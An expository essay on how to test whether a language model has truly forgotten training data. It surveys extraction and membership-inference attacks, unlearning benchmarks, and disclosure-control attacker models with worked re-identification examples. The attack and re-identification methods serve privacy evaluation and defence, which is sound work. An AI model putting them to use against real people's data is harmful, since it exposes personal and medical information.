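# Which Attacker to Assume When Testing Whether a Model Has Forgotten Data

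## What unlearning claims, and what a failed attack shows

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a machine-learning model. It is harder than deleting a row from a database, where an operator can check that the row is gone. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, often billions of numbers, which are adjusted repeatedly during training. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that there is no clean way to find and remove one training example from those numbers. For the same reason, nobody can confirm a removal by inspecting them. Instead, evaluators mostly attack the model, trying to extract the data or detect that the model was trained on it, and judge the unlearning by the result.

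### Why data has to come out

Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds. Machine-learning researchers often read the article as covering models trained on the data as well as the stored data, although Bogen and colleagues note that this reading is still open to dispute. Scrapping a whole model at one person's request would be extreme, since thousands of other people's data also went into it, so unlearning began as a search for a more proportionate response.

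Copyright is another major motive for unlearning, since authors and musicians may object to a model that trained on their work and can reproduce it. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026), an article for the music trade site Hypebot, discusses AI firms' claims that they can remove music after training. Developers also use unlearning to try to remove hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a toxin. This is less like deleting records, because such knowledge can be spread over many documents, none of them dangerous alone.

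### Exact and approximate removal

The forget set contains the training records that the model is supposed to forget, and the retain set contains the rest. The original model was trained on both sets. The unlearning procedure produces the unlearned model.

The surest procedure is to discard the original model and train a new one, the retrained model, on the retain set alone. This is exact unlearning, and it is prohibitively expensive for large models. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4. Some exact schemes cost less. One splits the training data into separate portions, trains a model on each and combines their predictions, so the operator has to retrain only the models whose portions contained the deleted data. But the operator has to set this up before the original training,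 and each portion has to be large enough to train a decent model.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the original model. Gradient ascent, for example, reverses the usual training step on the forget set, so that the model assigns that text less probability. A common variant adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage to the model's other abilities. These updates take little compute, but for large neural networks they generally come without a usable guarantee that the data has been forgotten, which is why testing matters so much.

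Evaluators use the retrained model as the standard because the forget set cannot have influenced a model that never trained on it. Training usually starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order, so two models trained on identical data end up with different parameters. The formal goal is therefore for unlearned models, as a population, to be indistinguishable from retrained ones. The standard is also only as good as the choice of examples in the forget set. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman it finds and still leave in photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes.

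### One word for three claims

Someone who says a model has unlearned a record may mean any of three things. The output claim is that the model does not produce the record's content. The membership claim is that nobody can tell from the model that the record was in the training data. The equivalence claim is that the model matches one retrained without the record.

Medical data shows why the membership claim matters. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for unlearning in language models, describes a diagnostic model from which a patient's records must be removed. Even if the model never prints a line of those records, an outsider who can detect that they were in the training data can connect the patient with the disease.

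Equivalence to a retrained model is a separate question from membership. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) assign the membership question to an attacker who can query only the final unlearned model, and the equivalence question to an honest evaluator who can train both unlearned and retrained models and compare their behaviour. If the two kinds of model come from the same distribution, even the best attacker can only guess which kind a given model is. But a model can hide membership well and still behave very differently from a retrained one.

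### Extraction and membership inference

An extraction probe tests the output claim. For example, one BBC story in *MUSE* reports that the MP Stuart McDonald has become the new treasurer of the Scottish National Party (SNP). A prober can type the story's opening words and see whether the model finishes the sentence with "new treasurer", or ask which post McDonald took.

Membership inference doesn't require the model to generate any text. Suppose an attacker has two BBC articles, one from the forget set and one the model never saw, and must tell which is which. The attacker measures the probability the model gives each successive word. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they trained on, so if one article averages 0.30 a word and the other 0.12 (invented figures), the attacker picks the first as the forgotten one. Hayes and colleagues set this up as a game in which a fair coin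 decides whether the attacker receives a forgotten record or an unseen one, so blind guessing wins half the time.

The results of an extraction probe depend on how the model picks its words. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer. Under sampling it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. If "leader" has a probability of 55% at some point and "treasurer" 20%, greedy decoding always produces "leader", while plain sampling produces "treasurer" in about one answer out of five. The temperature setting makes the probabilities more even or more lopsided, and the top-p setting limits the draw to the most probable tokens. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) object in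 *Leak@k* that unlearning benchmarks score greedy answers almost exclusively, although deployed chatbots commonly sample.

### TOFU, MUSE and the scoring of answers

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is one of two benchmarks that recur throughout this literature. It uses 200 authors invented by GPT-4, with 20 question-answer pairs about each. Models are trained on all the pairs and must then forget those about 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors, which form the forget set. Because these people do not exist, the evaluator knows the model could only have learned the facts from this training data, and can compare the result with a model that never trained on the forget set. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models.

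*MUSE* uses real text from BBC news articles published after August 2023 and from the Harry Potter books. It tests whether the model still reproduces passages, answers questions about the text, or shows signs that the text was in its training data. It also measures how unlearning affects the rest of the model.

Both benchmarks need a way to score answers, usually ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears, in the same order, in the model's answer. It suits short answers such as "the SNP's new treasurer", but it can give a high score to a full sentence that is wrong. One TOFU question asks for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a given date, and the reference answer is a sentence ending in "Moshe Ben-David". In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, a retrained model replies with a similar sentence ending in "Amos Golan". The reply contains about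 three quarters of the reference wording, but the name is wrong. An entailment score avoids this problem by having a separate language model judge whether the answer implies the reference answer, giving 1 if it does and 0 if it does not.

The scores show that one of the three claims can hold while another fails. Lee and colleagues report these results for the news articles, on a model with seven billion parameters. The text and question scores are ROUGE-L on a scale of 0 to 100. The membership score is the percentage by which an attack's result differs from its result on the retrained model, so the target is 0, and *MUSE* accepts anything within 5 points of it.

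| Model | Continues forget-set text | Answers forget-set questions | Membership score | Answers retain-set questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |

Judged by output alone, the model in the bottom row has forgotten the news more thoroughly than a model that never read it. But its membership score is very poor, because the procedure made the forgotten articles so improbable that an attacker can distinguish them from ordinary unseen news. Plain gradient ascent nearly passes on membership, but only because it damaged the model so badly that it can no longer answer questions about the retained news either, which makes it easy to tell apart from a retrained model. The retrained model satisfies the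 equivalence claim by definition, yet it scores 33.1 on questions about articles it never saw, so an evaluator who required a score of zero would fail it.

### What a failed attack shows

An attack's success is a lower bound on what the best attack would achieve. Suppose an evaluator unlearns ten TOFU authors, who are covered by 200 questions, and a probe recovers 40 of the answers. Any attacker able to run the same probe can recover at least 40. If the probe recovers none, the lower bound is zero, which holds for any model. A failed attack is evidence of forgetting only when there is some reason to think that the probe comes close to the best the attacker could do. Hayes and colleagues make this argument about membership tests and show that, with a stronger attack, they could easily tell many supposedly private unlearned models from retrained ones.

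Unlearning research, however, has often taken strong scores on standard benchmarks to mean that the knowledge has become inaccessible. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) identifies this as a central assumption of the field.

Lizzo and Heck (2026) challenge that assumption in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, using only translation. They unlearned TOFU facts in English from Llama 3, an open language model, and then tested for the same facts in English and other languages. The model passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi spelled in Roman letters, but failed in Hindi's own script. Poor translation probably doesn't explain the failure, since bilingual reviewers accepted 96.5% of a sample of 400 Hindi items. However, the experiment covers only one unlearning method in detail, and the facts are about invented people.

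An unlearned model passes TOFU's criterion when a statistical test detects no difference between it and a model never trained on the facts about the authors, so a pass is itself a failed attack. Failing in Hindi script shows that the unlearned model still behaves differently from one never trained on those facts. It does not show that someone could get an author's birthplace out of the model.

A more invasive test reads the model's internals. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder on the activations at each layer of unlearned models, using part of the forget set, and checked what it could recover from the rest. On TOFU, *MUSE* and WMDP (a benchmark of hazardous knowledge), it found that current methods mostly leave the content in the internal activations and make the model's output stage insensitive to it. Ordinary prompting could miss that content entirely. However, the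 attack requires access to the model's internals and some of the forgotten data, and many real attackers have neither.

Some tests are not sensitive enough to show anything about a particular record. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models to examine this. They removed one record at a time by retraining, which made the deletion certain, and checked whether a membership test could detect it. At the permitted rate of false alarms, the test missed many of the deletions, even though it performed better than chance on average. In one set of results, 7.8% of the deletions were detectable only when the evaluator looked at more of the model's internal activations. If a test cannot detect a deletion that certainly happened, its failure to detect one for the same record after an approximate update is not evidence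 for or against deletion.

A successful attack also needs careful interpretation, because a model can guess the right answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. A model retrained without the article containing the answer gave the correct number, 669, at least once in 64 sampled answers.

How strong an attack has to be before its failure counts depends on who might attack. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, takes this approach in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting training subjects' personal data out of it, by direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant. The assessment has to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the organisation or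 by another person. The opinion deals with anonymity and does not settle what satisfies a deletion request, but its standard is weaker than resistance to every conceivable attack and much stronger than resistance to whichever attack was easiest to run. Someone still has to decide who the other person is and what that person knows. Statistical disclosure control, the discipline of publishing data about people without exposing them, already has three types of attacker to choose from, called the prosecutor, the journalist and the marketer.

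## Three attackers from statistical disclosure control

Specialists in disclosure control devised these attackers for tables of personal data. Typically, a hospital or statistical agency holds one row per person and wants to share the rows with researchers without exposing anyone. The same kinds of attacker can target a forgotten training record, but the formulas need adapting because a model has no rows to count.

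Removing names, addresses and identity numbers from a dataset still leaves columns such as age, sex and postcode, which an outsider may know about a neighbour or find in a public register. These columns are called quasi-identifiers because a combination of them may fit only one person, even though no single column names anyone. *Protecting Privacy Using k-Anonymity* (El Emam and Dankar, 2008) lists several cases in which people were re-identified from such data. In one, a researcher found the medical record of the governor of Massachusetts by matching state employees' insurance data against the voter list for Cambridge.

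A column is a quasi-identifier only if an attacker could plausibly know its values, so the custodian has to make assumptions about the attacker before measuring anything. *Microdata*, a handbook chapter for national statistical institutes, calls these assumptions a disclosure scenario and describes two common ones. In the nosy neighbour scenario, the attacker knows a lot about one or two people and recognises one of them in the file. In the other, the attacker has a register that includes names and tries to match it against the file.

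Rows with the same values on all the quasi-identifiers form an equivalence class. If age and sex are the only quasi-identifiers, the 50-year-old men in a file make up one class, and an attacker who knows only age and sex cannot tell them apart. A file is k-anonymous if every class has at least k rows. To reach a chosen k, the custodian makes the values coarser, for instance by replacing exact ages with ten-year bands, and deletes rows whose classes are still too small. Custodians often choose k = 5 and take it to mean that nobody has more than a one-in-five chance of picking the right row, but whether that is true depends on the attacker.

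### What each attacker knows and wants

In El Emam and Dankar's account, the prosecutor wants to re-identify one particular person, such as a defendant, and knows that this person is in the file. The journalist does not know who is in the file and wants to re-identify anyone at all, to discredit the organisation that released the data. *A method for evaluating marketer re-identification risk* (Dankar and El Emam, 2010) covers the marketer, who wants to re-identify as large a share of the records as possible.

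The formulas use only f, the number of rows in a class in the released file; F, the number of people in the population who fit that class; and n, the number of rows in the whole file.

The prosecutor finds the f rows that match the target and picks one at random, which succeeds with probability 1/f. The custodian does not know who the target will be, so it assumes the target is in the smallest class of matching rows, where prosecutor risk reaches its maximum of 1/min f.

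The journalist has a register of the population. If F people in the register match a row, a random guess at which of them the row describes is right with probability 1/F. A sensible journalist targets the rarest combination of attributes, so the highest journalist risk is 1/min F, with the minimum taken over the combinations that appear in the file.

The marketer assigns a name to every row. Each class yields f/F correct matches on average, so the marketer risk, which is the expected share of correct matches in the whole file, is (1/n) × the sum of f/F over all classes.

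Suppose a small-town clinic releases ten rows about patients it tested for a heart condition, with sex and age band as the quasi-identifiers (invented figures).

| Class | Rows in the file (f) | People in the town (F) | Prosecutor's chance (1/f) | Journalist's chance (1/F) | Marketer's expected matches (f/F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in their 70s | 1 | 20 | 100% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Women in their 80s | 2 | 10 | 50% | 10% | 0.20 |
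| Men in their 90s | 2 | 4 | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Women in their 40s | 5 | 50 | 20% | 2% | 0.10 |
| Risk for the file | n = 10 | | 100% | 25% | 0.85 ÷ 10 = 8.5% |

The marketer's column is the least obvious one. Two of the rows belong to men in their nineties, and four such men live in the town, so the marketer gives the first row the right name with probability 1/4. If the marketer uses each name only once, the right name for the second row is still free with probability 3/4, and the marketer then picks it from the remaining three with probability 1/3, so the second row's probability is also 1/4. The expected number of matches is therefore 0.5. El Emam and Dankar (2013) prove in a patent application, *System and Method for Evaluating Marketer Re-identification Risk*, that f/F holds in general, whether or not the marketer reuses names.

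The risk of this file is therefore 100% from the prosecutor, 25% from the journalist and 8.5% from the marketer. The attackers also threaten different people. A prosecutor who wants the man in his seventies has only one row to choose from. A journalist would target the men in their nineties instead, because 20 men in the town fit the row of the man in his seventies. A fix aimed at one attacker may do nothing against another. If the clinic deletes the row for the man in his seventies, the highest prosecutor risk falls to 50%, but the journalist risk stays at 25% and the marketer risk rises slightly, to 8.9%, because the deleted row was less risky than average for the marketer.

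The three figures always follow the order prosecutor ≥ journalist ≥ marketer, as long as everyone in the file belongs to the population. *Utility-driven assessment of anonymized data via clustering* (Ferrão, Prata and Fazendeiro, 2022) gives this order. A class cannot have more people in the file than in the population, so 1/F never exceeds 1/f. The marketer's figure is the average of 1/F over all the rows, which cannot exceed the largest 1/F.

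The marketer's risk is lower than the prosecutor's because the marketer doesn't know who is in the file and because marketer risk measures average success instead of the worst case. If the marketer had a list of exactly the ten people in the clinic's file, F would equal f in every class. Each of the four classes would then yield one expected match, for a marketer risk of 4 out of 10, or 40%. Measuring average success therefore lowers the risk from 100% to 40%, and not knowing who is in the file lowers it further to 8.5%.

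Sources also use the labels less consistently than the formulas. Ferrão and colleagues distinguish the prosecutor from the journalist only by whether the attacker knows that the target is in the data, so someone who seeks a particular person but is unsure whether the file includes them counts as a journalist. One passage of the patent application uses "marketer attack" for an attack on one known person. A description of an attacker should therefore state what the attacker knows and what counts as success, rather than rely on a label.

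### k-map, and the cost of assuming the wrong attacker

Because k-anonymity counts rows in the released file, it limits what a prosecutor can do. The risk from a journalist depends on how many people in the population match, so the corresponding standard, k-map, requires at least k matching people for every combination of values in the file. The clinic's file satisfies k-map with k = 4, but k-anonymity only with k = 1.

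In the privacy blog post *k-map, the weird cousin of k-anonymity*, Ted illustrates the difference with two rows. One describes a 79-year-old in an Arizona ZIP code with about 20 residents, and the other describes a 42-year-old in a Chicago ZIP code with more than 100,000. Each may be the only row with its age and ZIP code in a small study, so k-anonymity treats them alike. But the Arizona row probably matches only one person in the country, while the Chicago row matches a thousand or more.

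A custodian who protects against a prosecutor when only a journalist is plausible loses data unnecessarily. El Emam and Dankar show this with a file of 14 people and a register of 31. To make the file 2-anonymous, the custodian has to use ten-year age bands and delete three of the 14 rows. The smallest matching class in the register then has four people, so the journalist's best chance of identifying someone is 25%, although the custodian meant to allow 50%. If the custodian makes the register 2-anonymous instead, five-year bands are enough, no rows are deleted, and the journalist's best chance is 50%.

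They found the same effect in three real datasets: 23,590 Ontario physicians, 95,412 American veterans and 101,034 records from fatal crashes. They treated each dataset as a population, drew 1,000 samples at every fraction from 10% to 90%, and made each sample 5-anonymous. For small samples, the journalist's chance of success was far below the intended 20%, and the procedure deleted up to half of the rows. The chance approached 20% only as the sample approached the whole population.

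Custodians nevertheless use k-anonymity far more than k-map, because they seldom have the register. El Emam and Dankar put the cost of building one for a single profession in Canada at $150,000 to $188,000. Canadian law also restricts voter lists to electoral purposes, so an honest custodian can't use them for this, though an intruder might. Custodians can instead estimate F from the sample. In El Emam and Dankar's tests, one established estimator, which may be fairly accurate on average, resulted in an actual risk well above the 20% limit, because a journalist attacks the smallest class, which average accuracy does not protect. A more cautious method, which tests statistically whether a class is large enough in the population, kept the risk below or very close to the limit. On a 10% sample of the physicians, its information loss was 45% of that from plain k-anonymity.

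So the custodian must first ask whether anyone could be certain that a particular person is in the file. El Emam and Dankar describe several ways someone could know this. The file may cover all or most of the population. Outsiders may be able to see who took part, as when a company survey takes employees away from work for half a day and their colleagues notice. Participants may also tell people themselves, which is common in clinical trials. If none of these applies, they recommend protecting against the journalist. If both attackers are plausible, they recommend k-anonymity because it is the stricter standard.

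### The Heritage Health Prize

Custodians have applied this reasoning to large releases. In April 2011 Heritage Provider Network (HPN), a health maintenance organisation in California, opened a competition with a prize of up to $3 million for predicting how many days patients would spend in hospital the following year. Entrants anywhere could download about 2.67 million insurance claims, covering 113,000 patients over three years. El Emam, Arbuckle and colleagues (2012), in *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data*, describe how they prepared the file.

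Entrants had to agree not to re-identify anyone, but HPN could hardly enforce that agreement worldwide. The team therefore assumed that the attacker would be an entrant who broke it, or someone who got the data from an entrant through a leak. The team excluded insurers, laboratories and other subcontractors, even though they knew a lot about the patients, because HPN relied on its existing contracts with them.

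The file was a small sample of HPN's patients, so the team assumed that an attacker could not know whether a given patient was in it. But they assumed the attacker would know whether someone was an HPN patient, which was pessimistic because most patients would not have known this themselves. They also limited how much the attacker knew about each patient's treatment, which they call the attacker's power, to five values for each quasi-identifier, for example five diagnoses and five lengths of stay.

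The team considered three attacks. A nosy neighbour, co-worker or ex-spouse might look for someone they knew, or an attacker might match the file against the California voter list or the state's hospital discharge database. The team measured the neighbour's attack by the highest 1/F, with HPN's patients as the population, and the other two by marketer risk. They needed to control only the neighbour's attack, because the voter list and the discharge database cover more people than HPN does, so their classes are at least as large, and an average risk cannot exceed the highest one. The team set the limit at 5%, which means at least 20 HPN patients in every class, and allowed 0.8% of records to exceed it.

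To check the result, a programmer who had not worked on the de-identification wrote a simulated attack. In each of 10,000 runs, the program first determined at random whether the target was in the file. If so, it picked a patient, gave the attacker some facts about that patient, found the matching records and chose one of them at random. It chose correctly in 0.84% of runs. The expected success rate was 0.0005% against the voter list and at most 1.7% against the discharge database.

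The team also tested an attacker with more knowledge than they had assumed. Raising the limit from five values per quasi-identifier to 15 increased the success rate only to 1.17%, partly because many patients had no more than five claims. Knowing which facts belonged together mattered more. An attacker who knew all the details of a single claim, such as the diagnosis and the length of stay for the same visit, succeeded in 3.67% of runs even with the original limit.

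These success rates are averages over random targets, including every run in which the target was not in the file. The risk would be higher for a patient whom the attacker knew to be in the file, or for one with an unusual history. The team removed some of those patients, namely people with HIV, abortions, or rare and visible diseases, because HPN would accept no risk for them. An outside analyst who examined a pre-release version noticed that information about doctors and clinics could help predict where a procedure took place. The team withheld a provider's identifier wherever it estimated that fewer than 20 providers shared the same pattern of treatment.

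### How many names an attacker will check

All of these formulas describe an attacker who makes a guess and stops. In Canada, a national broadcaster was more persistent. It obtained Health Canada's database of adverse drug event reports through an access-to-information request, matched one report to the obituary of a 26-year-old woman, contacted her family and used her death as an example in a story about the drug.

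A broadcaster cannot risk naming the wrong person, so a one-in-four guess is not enough. It has to contact the families until one confirms the match. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* (El Emam, Dankar and colleagues, 2013) accounts for this by adding two quantities to the model. M is the number of matches the attacker is willing to check, and p is the probability that a check gives a clear answer, since some families will be impossible to reach and others may lie. If F is larger than M + 1, the chance of a confirmed match is M × p / F.

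Suppose five obituaries fit a report and p is 0.9. An attacker who checks one of them succeeds with probability 0.9/5, or 18%. An attacker with the same data and knowledge who is willing to check all five has a 90% chance of getting a clear answer about the right person. If that check is inconclusive, the attacker can identify the person by elimination, provided the other checks rule out the other four people. This adds 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 6.6 percentage points, for a total of about 97%.

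The researchers applied the model to the 3,482 deaths in the Canadian database from 1997 to 2005. They had no complete obituary register, so they simulated 1,000 registers from official mortality statistics, which recorded almost two million deaths over the period. The table shows the share of reported deaths for which the chance of a confirmed match exceeded 20%. The released details in every row include age at death and sex.

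| Other details released | One check, p = 0.5 | One check, p = 0.9 | Every match checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Province and exact report date | 18.44% | 30.78% | 100% |
| Exact report date only | 1.95% | 5.05% | 100% |
| Province, month and year of report | 0.21% | 0.63% | 100% |

If the attacker makes only one check, replacing the exact date with the month removes nearly all of the high-risk records, and the researchers recommend releasing the data in that form. If the attacker checks every match, coarsening can't bring any record's risk below 20% unless p itself is below 20%. The researchers rely instead on the amount of work this attack would take. They report that the smallest matching group would contain more than 6,000 deaths, too many for anyone to check.

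That figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. At p = 0.9, a single check can have more than a 20% chance of success only if no more than four deaths match the report. The 0.63% in the table is about 22 people, and a broadcaster could contact four families for each of them. Cost may protect most people in the database, but it would not protect this group.

The number of checks to assume depends on the attacker's motive. In one extortion case, hackers demanded a ransom that worked out to $1.20 per patient. That would pay for only a few minutes of work at Ontario's minimum wage, so the researchers assume that an attacker who wants money makes one check. Based on known attacks, they consider 10 or 15 checks reasonable for reporters and other researchers trying to prove a point. By their formula, when p is 0.9, keeping the attacker's chance of success below 20% takes at least 68 people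 in every class if the attacker makes 15 checks, and five if the attacker makes one.

### The dispute over worst cases

When statistical agencies are uncertain about the attacker, they tend to assume a bad case. *Microdata* describes an intruder who has a register of the entire population, with no errors or missing values in the matching columns, and who tries to match every record. Real registers are incomplete and out of date, so this scenario should overestimate the true risk.

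*Enabling realistic health data re-identification risk assessment through adversarial modeling* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2021) argues that when custodians are this cautious and assume an attacker who knows every identifiable feature of a person, they overestimate the risk and edit the data heavily before sharing it. *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule* (Benitez and Malin, 2010) had already compared an attacker who has identifying information on the whole population with one limited to the voter lists available in practice. Xia and colleagues' model combines the prosecutor, journalist and marketer measures and calculates a probability for each person. The probability depends on the attacker's capabilities, such as the ability to obtain an outside source that names people, and on whether the person has chosen to reveal that they are in the dataset.

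They tested the model on data from more than a million patients of Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Under the worst-case assumption, the median risk was 0.987, so at least half of the patients were almost certain to be re-identified if anyone tried. The median reduction in risk was 90.1% when the attacker had to rely on voter registration lists and 100% when the attacker had to rely on social media posts. Results were similar for a wide range of attacker capabilities.

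This is good evidence that the worst case can be far from a typical one, but weaker evidence that the data would be safe to release. A 90.1% reduction from 0.987 leaves a risk of about 0.10, twice the limit in the Heritage Health Prize. The figure is also a median, so it doesn't show the risk to patients who are unusually easy to find. A marketer, who needs many matches, will do badly if most patients are hard to find, but a prosecutor needs only one match, and someone who has posted about their treatment under their own name may be much easier to find than the median patient.

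The opposing view is that nobody can list in advance what attackers will know. The blog post *Why the k in k-anonymity does not reflect any re-identification probability* argues this using a small table that lists each person as young, middle-aged or old. The published version is 2-anonymous, and two of its rows describe men whose age is "not young". An attacker who knows that the software makes values no coarser than necessary can infer that one man is middle-aged and the other old, because the software would have left their ages unchanged if they had been the same. The same reasoning recovers the ages in the other two rows. The attacker now has the original table, apart from the order of the rows, and can match it to a register as if nobody had anonymised it.

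The post then counts the pieces of background knowledge that might give an attacker this kind of advantage. It considers an attacker who has narrowed the original data down to two tables that differ in a single record, and who knows that the anonymising software gives a different output for each. If a record has n bits, there are at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 such situations. That is more than a million for records of 19 bits, which is far less than a line of text. The post concludes that a custodian cannot dismiss these attackers as rare.

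The count covers attackers who could exist and doesn't estimate how many do. In the formal version of the argument, the attacker also chooses the anonymising software, which a hospital would not allow. The post defends this by arguing that k-anonymity is a property of the output, so it should protect people whichever program produced it. That is a fair objection to treating k-anonymity as a guarantee, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how likely an attack on its own file is. The argument does expose a limit in the agencies' worst case. The scenario in *Microdata* is based on a pessimistic assumption about how good the register is, but it also assumes that the intruder has no other information, which is optimistic.

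A related criticism is that 1/k is the probability of re-identification only if the attacker has no reason to prefer one candidate to another. In the clinic's town, four men in their nineties fit two of the rows, so the journalist's chance is 1/4. If the journalist learns that two of the four have never been to the clinic, the chance rises to 1/2, although the file has not changed. Some attackers do not need to pick out a row at all. If both men in their nineties in the file tested positive, a prosecutor who knows that his neighbour is one of them learns the neighbour's result for certain, even though his chance of choosing the right row is 50%. Disclosure specialists call this attribute disclosure. The Heritage and adverse-event studies both set it aside, partly because every known attack on personal data had involved matching a person to a record.

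One way to defend the formulas is to interpret them more narrowly. *Estimating the re-identification risk per record in microdata* distinguishes perceived identification, where the intruder believes that a record belongs to the target, from true identification, where the record does belong to the target. Perceived identification depends on the intruder's prior beliefs, which an agency cannot know. The agency can instead define risk as the share of released records that a given matching rule would identify correctly. Under this definition, 1/F is the success rate of an intruder who picks at random from the people who fit a row. That figure is sound for this intruder but may be too low for one who knows more.

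A custodian who lacks facts about likely attackers still has to decide what to assume. Ted suggests that k-anonymity may be the safer choice when the custodian doesn't know which register an attacker could use, since it doesn't depend on the register. But the custodian must still guess which columns the attacker can match.

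## Writing down the attacker before the test

Anyone testing an unlearned model has to guess what an attacker can see and do. An attacker may see the model's probabilities or copy its weights (the numbers it learned in training), may have saved its answers from before the removal, and can ask it the same question a thousand times. An evaluator who writes these assumptions down before the test can say what a failed attack means. Writing them down first also makes it harder to decide, after seeing the results, that the only realistic attacker is the one who failed.

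In an invented example, a hospital trains a language model on its discharge letters and lets staff and patients query it. A patient, Anna, asks the hospital to remove her letter, and the hospital applies an approximate unlearning method.

### What the specification should contain

The specification should state whether the attacker knows that the person was in the training data. Anna's ex-husband drove her to the ward, so he can be almost certain that she was. Her employer knows only that she was away for two weeks.

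The description of the attacker should also include whether they know about the removal. Anna may have told people about her request, or the model's behaviour may reveal the removal. An attacker who suspects a removal can check for text to which the model gives an unusually low probability, as well as text to which it gives an unusually high one.

Every test depends on how much of the record the attacker already has. An attacker with the first line of Anna's letter can ask the model to continue it, while someone with only her name has to ask a question. Membership inference usually requires the record itself, or something close to it, which limits who can use it. A person who already has the whole letter knows the diagnosis and would learn only that the hospital trained on the letter. The limit is weaker for models trained on photographs, since pictures of a person's face are often easy to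 find.

There are roughly three levels of access to the model. Most chatbot users see only text. Some programming interfaces also return token probabilities. Someone with the weights can get both, read the internal activations, train the model further, and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. The hospital can limit and log queries to its own server, but not queries to a copy on someone else's computer.

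An attacker may also have a copy of the model from before unlearning. If the hospital published the original model, unlearning does not change the copies people have already downloaded. A former employee might have only a few saved answers, but even these can be compared with the model's answers after unlearning, so the specification should list them.

Whether the attacker knows the unlearning method and whether the attack uses that knowledge need separate entries. An adaptive attacker designs the attack around the method, for instance by looking for the particular kind of damage the method does. An attacker who knows the method but runs a standard attack is not adaptive.

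The last entry is how many queries the attacker can make and how many of the answers they can check. If a hundred answers about Anna name twelve different conditions, her ex-husband has narrowed the possibilities but still doesn't know which one she has. The Canadian broadcaster had the same problem when several obituaries matched one report, but it could call the families to check.

### Which test fits which attacker

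Testers can match the three attackers from disclosure control to unlearning tests. This analogy is not an established standard, but it helps them choose what to measure.

As a prosecutor, Anna's ex-husband already knows that her letter was in the data, so he would learn nothing from a successful membership test. The threat is that he extracts the rest of the letter, so the evaluator should run extraction probes that start from what he knows. The relevant result is Anna's, or the most exposed patient's if the hospital can't predict whom a prosecutor will target.

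A reporter who wants to show that the hospital trained on patients' letters without permission is closer to a journalist attacker. The reporter doesn't know whose letters the hospital used and needs only one confirmed case. A membership test fits if the reporter has letters to try, perhaps volunteered by patients. False alarms matter a great deal, because one wrong accusation could discredit the story.

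A data broker who wants diagnoses for as many former patients as possible is a marketer. To test against this attacker, the evaluator tries to extract every record in the forget set and reports the share recovered. Most extraction benchmark scores are averages of this kind, so they measure a marketer's success even when the reason for unlearning is one person's right to erasure.

The analogy is limited because a model has no equivalence classes. Without a group size from which to calculate a risk such as 1/f, the evaluator has to measure the risk by attacking the model. Whether the model outputs Anna's diagnosis depends on how strongly her letter affected the weights, on similar letters in the retain set and on the wording of the question.

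A model that samples its words can also give a different answer each time it receives the same prompt, so an attacker who fails once may succeed by trying again. An attacker who downloads a table, by contrast, has all of it at once, and any further effort goes into checking names.

A model can also reveal that data was removed. If a clinic deletes a row before it publishes a file, readers usually see no gap. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) proposes an unlearning method of the same name for language models. Models treated with it sometimes answer questions about forgotten content with gibberish. The researchers consider this safer than a plausible wrong answer and suggest that a provider could convert it to "I don't know". But if the hospital's model gives gibberish or "I don't know" only when asked about Anna, her employer can infer that the hospital removed something about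 her.

Finally, the order prosecutor ≥ journalist ≥ marketer no longer holds, because extraction and membership tests measure different things. On the *MUSE* news articles, one method left less text for a prosecutor to extract than retraining did, but made the articles easy for a journalist to detect. So a model that passes the prosecutor's test may still be vulnerable to the other two attackers.

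### Three meanings of "worst case"

A "worst-case" test may assume the most knowledgeable attacker, assume the most persistent one, or report the result for the most exposed person. An evaluator can make any one of these choices without the others.

Suppose the hospital removes ten letters. When an attacker asks about a patient by name, 20% of sampled answers give the right diagnosis for Anna and 0.1% do for each of the other nine patients. If the attacker also has the first line of each letter, the rates rise to 50% for Anna and 1% for each of the others. The table shows the chance that the right diagnosis appears at least once. All figures are invented.

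| Attacker knows | Answers per patient | Mean over ten patients | Highest for any patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 1 | 2.1% | 20% |
| Name | 10 | 9.8% | 89% |
| Name and first line | 1 | 5.9% | 50% |
| Name and first line | 10 | 19% | 99.9% |

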